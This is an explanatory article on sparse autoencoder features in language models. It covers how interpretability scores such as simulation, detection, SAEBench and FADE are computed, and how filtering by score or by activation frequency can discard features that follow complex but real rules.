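# Interpretable and uninterpretable features: how filtering by interpretability score can discard features with complex behaviour

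## Learned features and the practice of filtering them

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its output from its input. Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Researchers can read every number inside such a model, but they lack a way to say what the numbers mean. A common approach since 2023 has been to train a second, simpler network that re-expresses those numbers as a long list of "features", each of which ideally stands for one thing that a person could name. Many of the features don't seem to, and researchers often set those aside and study the rest. The concern is that a feature may be hard to name because its behaviour is complicated, not because it is meaningless.

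### Activations, neurons and superposition

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. The two places in the model that matter most are the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is the part of a layer that contains the neurons. Each neuron combines the incoming numbers, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. The neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero.

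*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one coherent concept is monosemantic. You learn rather little about a text from knowing that a polysemantic neuron fired on it.

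The standard explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts appear in any one passage, the network can represent each concept as its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference when two concepts appear together. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so its activity looks like a jumble when studied alone. On this account, the right unit to study is the direction rather than the neuron.

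The explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (positive and negative firing counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, there is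 still a case for learned directions in the residual stream, where several of the largest efforts to find them have been made. In any case, few interpretability tools work on neurons today, as Shone and Dunlap point out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a set of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the few that remain:

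$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, of length $n$, and $M$ is the number of features, usually much larger than $n$. The vector $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of feature $i$, and the number $b_i$ is its bias, which sets how strongly $x$ must match $w_i$ before the feature fires. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. In the decoder, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

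Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this loss small, on average, over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions $d_i$ have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and a worse reconstruction, while a low $\lambda$ gives a better reconstruction from features that are harder to interpret.

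A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation vector has only two numbers and the SAE has four features:

| Feature | Direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | rivers and lakes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | nouns after "the" |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | money and lending |
| 4 | (0, −1) | verbs |

Let each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, let every bias be −0.5, and let the decoder's constant be zero. The model processes "They fished from the bank", and its activation vector at "bank" is (3, 2). Feature 1 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and feature 2 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Features 3 and 4 get −3.5 and −2.5, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder adds 2.5 × (1, 0) to 1.5 × (0, 1) and gets (2.5, 1.5), a little short of the original. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 0.4, so the loss is 0.9. Setting feature 2 to zero would add 3.75 to the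 error and reduce the penalty by 1.5$\lambda$, so it would lower the loss only if $\lambda$ were above 2.5. If the sentence had been "They borrowed from the bank", the vector might have been (−3, 2), and features 2 and 3 would have fired on the same word.

The last column of the table is invented to help the reader. Training produces only numbers, and no term in the loss depends on whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hope that sparsity will lead to understandable features, but they have to check after training.

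Newer SAEs keep this structure but change how they enforce sparsity. TopK versions keep only the $k$ largest feature activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) mainly use JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a threshold learned for each feature. Their sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active instead of how strongly they activate. They also call the SAE's units "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model actually uses. The more common term, "feature", blurs that distinction.

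### What a researcher sees

A newly learned feature is identified only by a number. To find out what it might represent, a researcher first collects passages of text that activate it, with each token shaded by the strength of the activation. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied activates on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

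Researchers also look at which output tokens the feature promotes. In the simplest version, they multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights to calculate how much the feature promotes or suppresses each token in the vocabulary. For the Arabic feature, the top tokens are Arabic characters and fragments of them. This is useful corroboration because the SAE's training did not use the output weights. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature from the model's activations, the model also got worse at predicting Arabic text.

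Even a simple feature can follow a more complicated rule than its label suggests. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a feature that fires on apostrophes. Removing it mostly lowers the probability the model gives to a following "s". The feature doesn't fire on all apostrophes, and separate features cover those in words like "we'll" and "don't".

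### Why researchers filter

There are far too many features for anyone to study like this. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features and that studies tend to inspect about a hundred by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 64 years without a break to get through the largest. Researchers therefore mostly use language models to interpret features. One model writes a short explanation of each feature from its activating examples. A model then tests the explanation to produce an interpretability score, which most often measures how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active. Websites such as Neuronpedia show each feature's explanation,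 score and examples on one page.

Some features never fire. Of the 4,096 features in their main SAE, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 "dead" ones, which were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Together these were 11% of the total. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, from smallest to largest, about 2%, 35% and 65% of features were dead. Better training can nearly eliminate dead features. The Qwen team, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), added a loss term to discourage them, and almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number. Dropping a feature that never fires loses nothing on the data at hand, but a feature dropped because nobody can describe it does fire, and the decoder uses it.

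Filtering also helps a paper give its readers examples they can understand. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks the features of an image model by activation, inspects the top 100, and picks eight "visually interpretable" ones, such as landing gear and cockpits, for its experiments. This is a sensible way to choose illustrations. Some filters use criteria other than readability. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists each feature with the model's error rate on the inputs that activate it, which helps users find features worth a closer look.

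Researchers use filtered sets of features in different ways, and the harm a bad filter can do varies with the use. Some count the features that pass. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of molecular structure, first screens features by how often they fire, then classes a feature as interpretable if a judge can pick out an intruder from among its genuine examples at least half the time.

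Other papers compare SAEs with one another, and the timing of the filtering matters a good deal in these comparisons. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages a score over 100 features from each SAE, drawn from those that passed two filters. Two SAEs could therefore have the same average even if the filters removed most of the features from one and hardly any from the other. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages over all 1,000 features in its sample and gives a zero to any feature whose explanation fails outright, so these features lower the average.

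A third use is tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model gets from input to output. Anthropic (2025) describes this as finding interpretable features and then describing how they interact. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the researchers labelled features by hand. The features came from tools closely related to SAEs, and each tool had 163,840 features. A circuit diagram explains little if most of its features have no names, which is a reason to prefer features that can be named.

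The last use is steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations: $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the original vector, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength (negative to suppress). The Qwen team found that its model sometimes inserted Chinese into English answers, traced this to a Chinese-language feature, and stopped it by suppressing that feature. Researchers commonly find the right feature either by comparing activations on texts with and without the wanted property or by searching the features' written explanations. The search will miss any feature whose explanation is missing or wrong.

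### A simple feature and a complex one

A hypothetical feature might fire only on the word "Thursday", so that all its activating examples contain that word. A language model could explain the feature in two words, and the explanation would predict its activity almost perfectly.

The second feature fires when something in the text is still open and about to close. Inside brackets it fires on the last word before the closing bracket, in quoted speech on the final punctuation before the quotation mark, and in computer code on the last line of a loop. This is a definite rule, and the model that contains the feature may rely on it whenever it has to close a bracket. But the feature's activating examples are a surname, a full stop and a line of Python. A language model shown that list might well write "miscellaneous tokens in varied texts", which doesn't help predict when the feature fires, so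 the feature would get a low score.

Hard filtering drops every feature that scores below a cut-off and treats the rest as the whole set. It keeps the first feature but drops the second, along with a third that fires more or less at random. The score alone doesn't distinguish the second from the third. As Kim and colleagues put it, a low score conflates failures of the SAE with failures of the model that writes the explanation.

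Features with many cases occur in practice. Templeton and colleagues found one that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on adding a string to a number. They tested one hand-made input after another and concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they forced it on, the model reported an error in code that had none. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was much easier to recognise, since its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge.

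### Claims of existence and claims of proportion

A filtered set can support the claim that such features exist, because one well-tested example is enough, however many others the researcher discarded. Supporting the claim that most features are like this requires counting the discarded ones too. Bricken and colleagues separate the two claims. They offer their detailed studies of single features as an "existence proof", admit that these are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and then use broader samples to ask how interpretable the typical feature is. Those samples still come from the 3,636 features left after the exclusions. Templeton and colleagues make the same distinction when they introduce the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

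Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, 600 pass the cut-off, and 570 of those respond to a single word or topic. Then 95% of the filtered features are simple, but the share in the whole SAE could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on the 400 unexamined features. If simple features are more likely to pass the cut-off, the true share is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

Estimating what proportion of features are interpretable requires a random sample taken before any filtering by interpretability. For *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, researchers randomly sampled 768 features from six SAEs, had a language model score them, checked some by hand, and judged about 10% not interpretable. The number of interpretable features is not a substitute for the proportion. In *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses SAE features to find the topics in a collection of documents, letting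 more features fire per document generally raised the number that passed a lenient check, but the share that passed fell.

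## What "interpretable" means and how it is scored

Papers in this field use "interpretable" for at least five different properties, and a feature can have some of them without the others. The significance of a figure like the 10% in *Llama Scope* therefore depends on which property the researchers were checking for.

### Five properties under one word

In the loosest sense, a feature is interpretable if a person who looks at its activating examples sees a clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, make this testable. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, and can therefore tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even without being able to put the pattern into words.

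Most scoring demands more, namely a short written explanation that predicts when the feature is active. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, state this requirement with sets. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and $P$ the set of inputs that have the property named in the explanation. Then

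$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and a good explanation makes both precision and recall high. It also has to be simple. As Makelov and colleagues point out, the property that fits $F$ perfectly is membership of $F$ itself, and a list of every activating input explains nothing.

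A unit can respond to several unrelated concepts and still have an accurate description, so "interpretable" does not mean "monosemantic", though some writers treat the two as synonyms. For example, "fires on Korean text and on HTTP requests" is short and easy to check. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explicitly accepts such descriptions, provided that they name everything the feature responds to.

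A feature is sensitive if it fires on most inputs that resemble its activating examples. Sensitivity is close to recall, except that inputs are compared with those examples rather than with a written description. A feature may also count as interpretable because someone can describe its effect on the model's output, regardless of what makes it fire.

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire on about half of all mentions of watermelon and on nothing else, with no visible difference between the mentions that activate it and those that don't. Another hypothetical feature might fire on the sixth word of every sentence. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a real example, a feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words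 associated with reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern.

| | Half the watermelons | Sixth word | "Reputation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees a pattern | Yes | Only by thinking to count | Not in the inputs |
| A short explanation predicts activation | Partly | Yes, once someone finds it | Weakly |
| Monosemantic | Yes | Yes, if a position is a concept | Judged by output, yes |
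| Sensitive | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Effect on output can be described | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The watermelon feature looks ideal on a page of activating examples, since they all mention a watermelon. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5, which makes $F_1$ about 0.67. Discovering this requires collecting more mentions of watermelon and checking whether the feature fires on them. Real features have the same fault in milder form. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a case it calls absorption, in which a feature for tokens that start with S might fire on 95% of such tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. This happens because the SAE has a more specific feature for the missed tokens, and its sparsity is better if only one of the two fires.

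The rule for the sixth-word feature is hard to find because the activating tokens seem unrelated, but anyone who is told the rule can verify it in seconds. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives a related example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be indicating that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and the activating tokens would look the same in both cases.

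The "reputation" feature got a detection score (defined below) of 0.6. Guessing gets 0.5 in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues argue that features like this are easier to describe by their output. To describe the inputs, an explanation would have to approximate all the computation the model uses to work out that a word about reputation is likely to come next. That gets harder as models become more capable, while the output may stay simple.

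### From activating passages to a score

The standard pipeline was first applied to neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 first read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

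Most explanations scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI remarked that most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many of the interesting ones. So the gap between what scores well and what researchers want to understand was visible from the start. The researchers also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons, starting from a random direction in one layer's activations and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score of its own explanation. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course summary, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. This is encouraging for the use of directions instead of neurons, though a search that rewards ease of explanation will naturally find directions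 that are easy to explain.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features and made it cheap enough to run on millions of them. Their pipeline goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. For each feature, select 40 activating passages of 32 tokens. Mark the activating tokens and list their strengths after each passage.
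3. Show the passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a concise description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model, the scorer, along with fresh passages, and ask which of them fit.
5. Compare the scorer's answers with the recorded activations.

The choices made at each step affect the result. If the explainer is given only the passages with the strongest activations, it tends to write a narrow description that fails on weaker ones. If it is given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, its description covers more of what the feature does but is sometimes too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues could detect this trade-off because they scored explanations on all ten deciles of activation strength, rather than only on the strongest activations.

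Passage length also matters, because a feature that depends on something a hundred tokens back can't be understood from a 32-token passage. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to handle such features poorly and left them for future work, noting that bad explanations are easy to filter out because scoring takes little compute. Filtering is a reasonable way to manage explanations, but a researcher who also drops the features risks losing every one that depends on distant context.

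### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues used. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation $s_t$ for each token $t$. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

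where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages over all the tokens. A perfect set of predictions gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give about 0.

Suppose that a feature fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and that its explanation is "the word bank". In a ten-token passage about fishing, the scorer predicts 1 on "bank" and 0 elsewhere. The feature's activations match these predictions exactly, so $r$ = 1. If we add a ten-token passage about mortgages, the scorer again predicts 1 on "bank", but the feature stays at 0, and $r$ over the twenty tokens falls to 0.69. The test therefore shows that the explanation is too broad only if it includes passages that contain "bank" but don't activate the feature. Researchers have often run simulation on activating passages alone, or on a mixture of the strongest activations and random text, which seldom contains "bank".

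Simulation is also expensive because the scorer has to deal with every token. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation and $588 with detection. They also preferred detection because SAE features are zero almost everywhere, so most of what there is to predict is whether a feature fires.

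In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and answers yes or no for each: does this passage activate the feature? With $M$ passages, true labels $y_m$ and answers $\hat{y}_m$ (1 for active, 0 for inactive), the simplest score is accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating from the scorer than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half:

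$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\left(\mathbf{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[q_i = q_j]\right)$$

Here $q$ is the scorer's rating of a passage, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of active and inactive passages. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC reduces to balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive passages. An uninformed scorer gets 0.5 however many passages of each kind there are. Plain accuracy lacks this property, which matters a good deal for SAEBench.

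Fuzzing is a version of detection that tests individual tokens. The scorer sees passages in which some tokens are marked, and judges for each passage whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. The formulas are the same as for detection, with $y_m$ = 1 when the marked tokens in passage $m$ activate the feature. Suppose the feature activates on "bank" in "They fished from the bank". A scorer given the explanation "the word bank" would correctly accept a mark on "bank" and reject one on "fished", even though the explanation doesn't mention rivers. Detection would expose this omission if the test included passages that use "bank" in the financial sense. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores because an explanation that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

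To test whether the scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent evidence that the scores measure how good an explanation is. However, the raters would also have given low marks to a poor explanation of a feature with a clear pattern.

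Purity, which comes from Puri and colleagues, reverses the roles. A language model rates passages of ordinary text by how clearly they express the described concept: 0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear. The partial cases are thrown out. The remaining passages go in order of how strongly they activate the feature, and purity is the average precision of that ordering:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{j} (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

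For the first $j$ passages in the list, $p_j$ is the share that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that they include. Suppose five passages remain and the concept is present in those with the strongest and third-strongest activations. Then AP = ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83. If it is present in the second and fifth instead, AP = ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅖ = 0.45. A feature that fires strongly on things outside its description will have low purity. A random ordering scores roughly the share of passages that express the concept, so the baseline depends on the sample.

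Simulation, detection and fuzzing all measure how well an explanation predicts activation. Purity comes closest to testing monosemanticity, though only relative to the description. None of the four methods changes the model's output, and in their usual form none would reveal that the watermelon feature fails to activate on half of the watermelon examples. A feature's score can also change substantially when only the sample of passages changes, as van der Ben and colleagues found.

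### SAEBench's fourteen passages

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, and its interpretability score is a form of detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure most fully in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They used the score to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering and found only a weak association. For each feature, SAEBench collects 29 windows of 21 tokens. Twelve surround the feature's strongest activations, seven come from weaker activations, with the stronger of these more likely to be selected, and ten are random.

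The explainer receives ten of the strongest windows and five of the weaker ones, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. The judge receives the description and the remaining fourteen windows (two of the strongest, two of the weaker and the ten random ones), unmarked and in random order. It lists the windows that it predicts will activate the feature, or answers "None". A window counts as active if any token in it activates the feature at more than 1% of the maximum found in the strongest windows. The score is the fraction of the fourteen windows that the judge classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge.

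For a feature that rarely fires, the ten random passages will nearly always be inactive, which leaves four active passages and ten inactive ones. Various ways of answering then give these scores:

| What the judge does | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lists exactly the four active passages | 14/14 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lists two of the four and nothing else | 12/14 = 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Answers "None" | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.50 |
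| Lists four passages at random | 0.59 on average | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin for each passage | 0.50 on average | 0.50 |
| Lists all fourteen | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.50 |

A judge that answers "None" every time gets 0.71 without reading anything. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore pass a feature whose explanation had not helped the judge to recognise a single active passage. Odder still, a judge that is misled by a bad explanation into listing four wrong passages gets 6/14, or 0.43, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.71 may reflect only how willing the judge is to guess. One remedy is to rescale the score so that the baseline becomes zero:

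$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 10/14}{1 - 10/14}$$

On this scale, finding two of the four active passages with no false alarms gets 0.5. Balanced accuracy would serve as well.

The baseline also varies between features. The sixth-word feature fires once in every sentence of six words or more, so most random windows of 21 tokens will contain an activation. If eight of the ten do, twelve of the fourteen passages are active, so a judge that answers "None" gets 2/14 and one that lists everything gets 12/14, or 0.86. The description "ordinary prose" would be enough to get that higher score. Dense features generally have this problem, so the same cut-off means different things for rare and dense features.

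The watermelon feature scores 14/14, even though it fires on only half of the mentions of watermelon. All fifteen passages shown to the explainer mention watermelon, so the description is "watermelon". The four active passages in the test also mention it, and the ten random ones almost certainly don't. The test would reveal the mismatch only with passages that mention watermelon but don't activate the feature, and random sampling will hardly ever supply them.

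Karvonen and colleagues designed the test to compare whole SAEs by their average score over 1,000 features from each. A baseline that is the same for both SAEs does little harm to that comparison. It matters when someone uses a single feature's score, based on four active passages, to decide whether to keep that feature.

### Three sources of a low score

A feature can score low because it follows no rule that a short description could express, because the explainer missed a rule that exists, or because the scorer misapplied a good explanation. Paulo and Belrose object to explanation-based scoring on these grounds. They propose skipping the explanation and having a judge pick out an intruder among activating examples.

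The most direct way to separate the three is to change one and hold the others fixed. Puri and colleagues varied the explainer while keeping the same evaluating model and the same SAE, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average purity was 0.35 with descriptions from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest explainer, which often failed to answer in the required format. With GPT-4o it was 0.73. Dropping the features that scored low with Llama would therefore have largely filtered on the explainer's failures. Differences among the better explainers were small, with GPT-4o mini reaching 0.70. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both resembled a human's. Either these explainers had found most of what a short description can convey, or they were all limited by the same handful of short passages. All of these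 models date from 2024, so the comparisons don't show how well current ones can do.

Puri and colleagues also compared evaluating models against GPT-4o. Among passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing a concept, Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 21%, GPT-4o mini on 79% and Llama 3.3 70B on 93%. These percentages measure agreement with a stronger model, not correctness, but GPT-4o mini is SAEBench's judge, and it differed from GPT-4o on about a fifth of the clear cases.

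Changing models shows how much each component matters on average. Puri and colleagues propose FADE, a framework meant to diagnose the mismatch between an individual feature and its description. It uses four measures, including purity.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. The evaluating model writes new passages from the description alone, and these compete with passages drawn at random from ordinary text. The score is |2 × AUC − 1|, where the AUC is now the probability that a written passage activates the feature more strongly than a random one. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only, comparing passages that the evaluating model rated as expressing the concept with those it rated as lacking it. Faithfulness concerns the output. The program multiplies the feature's activation by various factors while the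 model writes, and the evaluating model judges what share of the continuations contain the concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

$\mathbf{R}$ lists that share for each factor, and $R_0$ is the share when the feature is set to zero.

Diagnosing a problem requires reading the scores together. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its description is just "belt". A model asked to write about belts will write about trousers and buckles, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural text that activates the feature does contain the word "belt". The feature is therefore fine, but its description needs repair. A second feature has a description that fits its main concept, but its purity is low because it also fires strongly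 on other things. Puri and colleagues class it as clearly polysemantic. In a third case, the description is too broad, which lowers both responsiveness and purity.

The "belt" pattern was common enough to form a visible cluster among the SAE features. On average, SAE features had lower clarity than the neurons of the same model (0.57 against 0.67) but higher purity (0.69 against 0.61), so which of the two is more interpretable depends on the measure. Whether larger SAEs are more interpretable also depends on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both found that scores rise as SAEs get larger. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.46 in one with about 65,000, and that purity fell slightly. They suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to state exactly what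 each feature responds to.

Measures can also disagree within one set of units. Puri and colleagues found that the top 10% of a sample of neurons by simulation score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. Descriptions based on the output tokens that a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness of the methods they compared (0.29, against 0.21 for their own method, which uses activating passages) and the lowest clarity (0.38 against 0.57). For a feature like "reputation", describing the inputs well and describing the output well may take two different texts, and a pipeline that stores one explanation per feature can keep only one of them.

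FADE narrows down the cause of a low score but doesn't always identify it. If the evaluating model writes passages about watermelons, half of them activate the watermelon feature and half tie with the random passages at zero, so the AUC is 0.75 and clarity is 0.5, while purity stays high. These scores are more informative than SAEBench's 14/14, but they also match the "belt" pattern, so they don't show whether a better description would fix the score or the feature itself is unreliable. To find out, someone has to rewrite the description and score it again.

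Low purity matters more directly for filtering because it can result from either a polysemantic feature or an incomplete description of a feature with a single concept. Suppose the explainer noticed only the brackets in the previous section's example, a feature that fires when a bracket, a quotation or a loop is about to close. The feature would also fire strongly on quotations and code, the evaluating model would rate those passages as lacking the concept, and purity would be low. A polysemantic feature would get the same result if its description covered only one of its concepts. Puri and colleagues assume that a passage either contains a concept or doesn't, that concepts are rare in ordinary text, that a feature fires much more strongly where its concept is present, and that it affects the output accordingly. They call these necessary simplifications that won't always hold. The sixth-word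 feature breaks the assumption about rarity. The closing feature fits all four assumptions, and its purity is low only because the description is incomplete.

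## Where cut-offs are placed and how reliably they sort features

A low score can come from the feature, the explainer or the scorer. But many of the features researchers set aside never get a score, because an earlier filter removed them.

Researchers filter features by at least six properties: the interpretability score, how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, how many activating examples it has, whether it still fires when those examples are shortened, and whether it matches an entry in a list of known concepts. None of these properties has an agreed cut-off, and some papers use "interpretable" for the features that pass, even when the filter did not test whether anyone could understand them.

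### Filters that act before any score

The mildest filter removes features that never fire. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each layer, they inspected 30 randomly chosen live features, meaning features that do fire. In GPT-2 Small, they judged 60% to 97% of these interpretable, depending on the layer, with an average of 80%.

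"Live" means that dead features are excluded from the denominator. If a third of an SAE's features were dead and 80% of the rest were interpretable, the share of the whole dictionary would be 53%. Either figure can be the right one to report, but the two aren't directly comparable. The samples are also small: if 24 of 30 features are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval for the layer runs from about 63% to 90%. The inspectors saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and which earlier tokens each feature drew on, so a feature that depends on distant context had a better chance of being judged interpretable here than in SAEBench, which uses windows of 21 tokens.

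Other filters require a minimum activation or a minimum number of examples. In their study of how stable scores are, van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active if its highest activation exceeded 0.1 in Pythia-160M or 100 in Apertus-8B. The Apertus cut-off is a thousand times higher because activations in that model's SAE run into the hundreds and thousands. A cut-off that suits one SAE may therefore be meaningless for another.

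They also calculated the effect of requiring ten activating passages for each feature. In 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from a general collection of text, 244 of the sampled Apertus features fired at least once, but only 130 fired in at least ten passages. Some of the others would have reached ten in a larger sample, so which features pass this filter depends partly on how much text the researcher runs. It also depends on the kind of text. Of the Pythia features, 258 fired on the general collection and 215 on Wikipedia.

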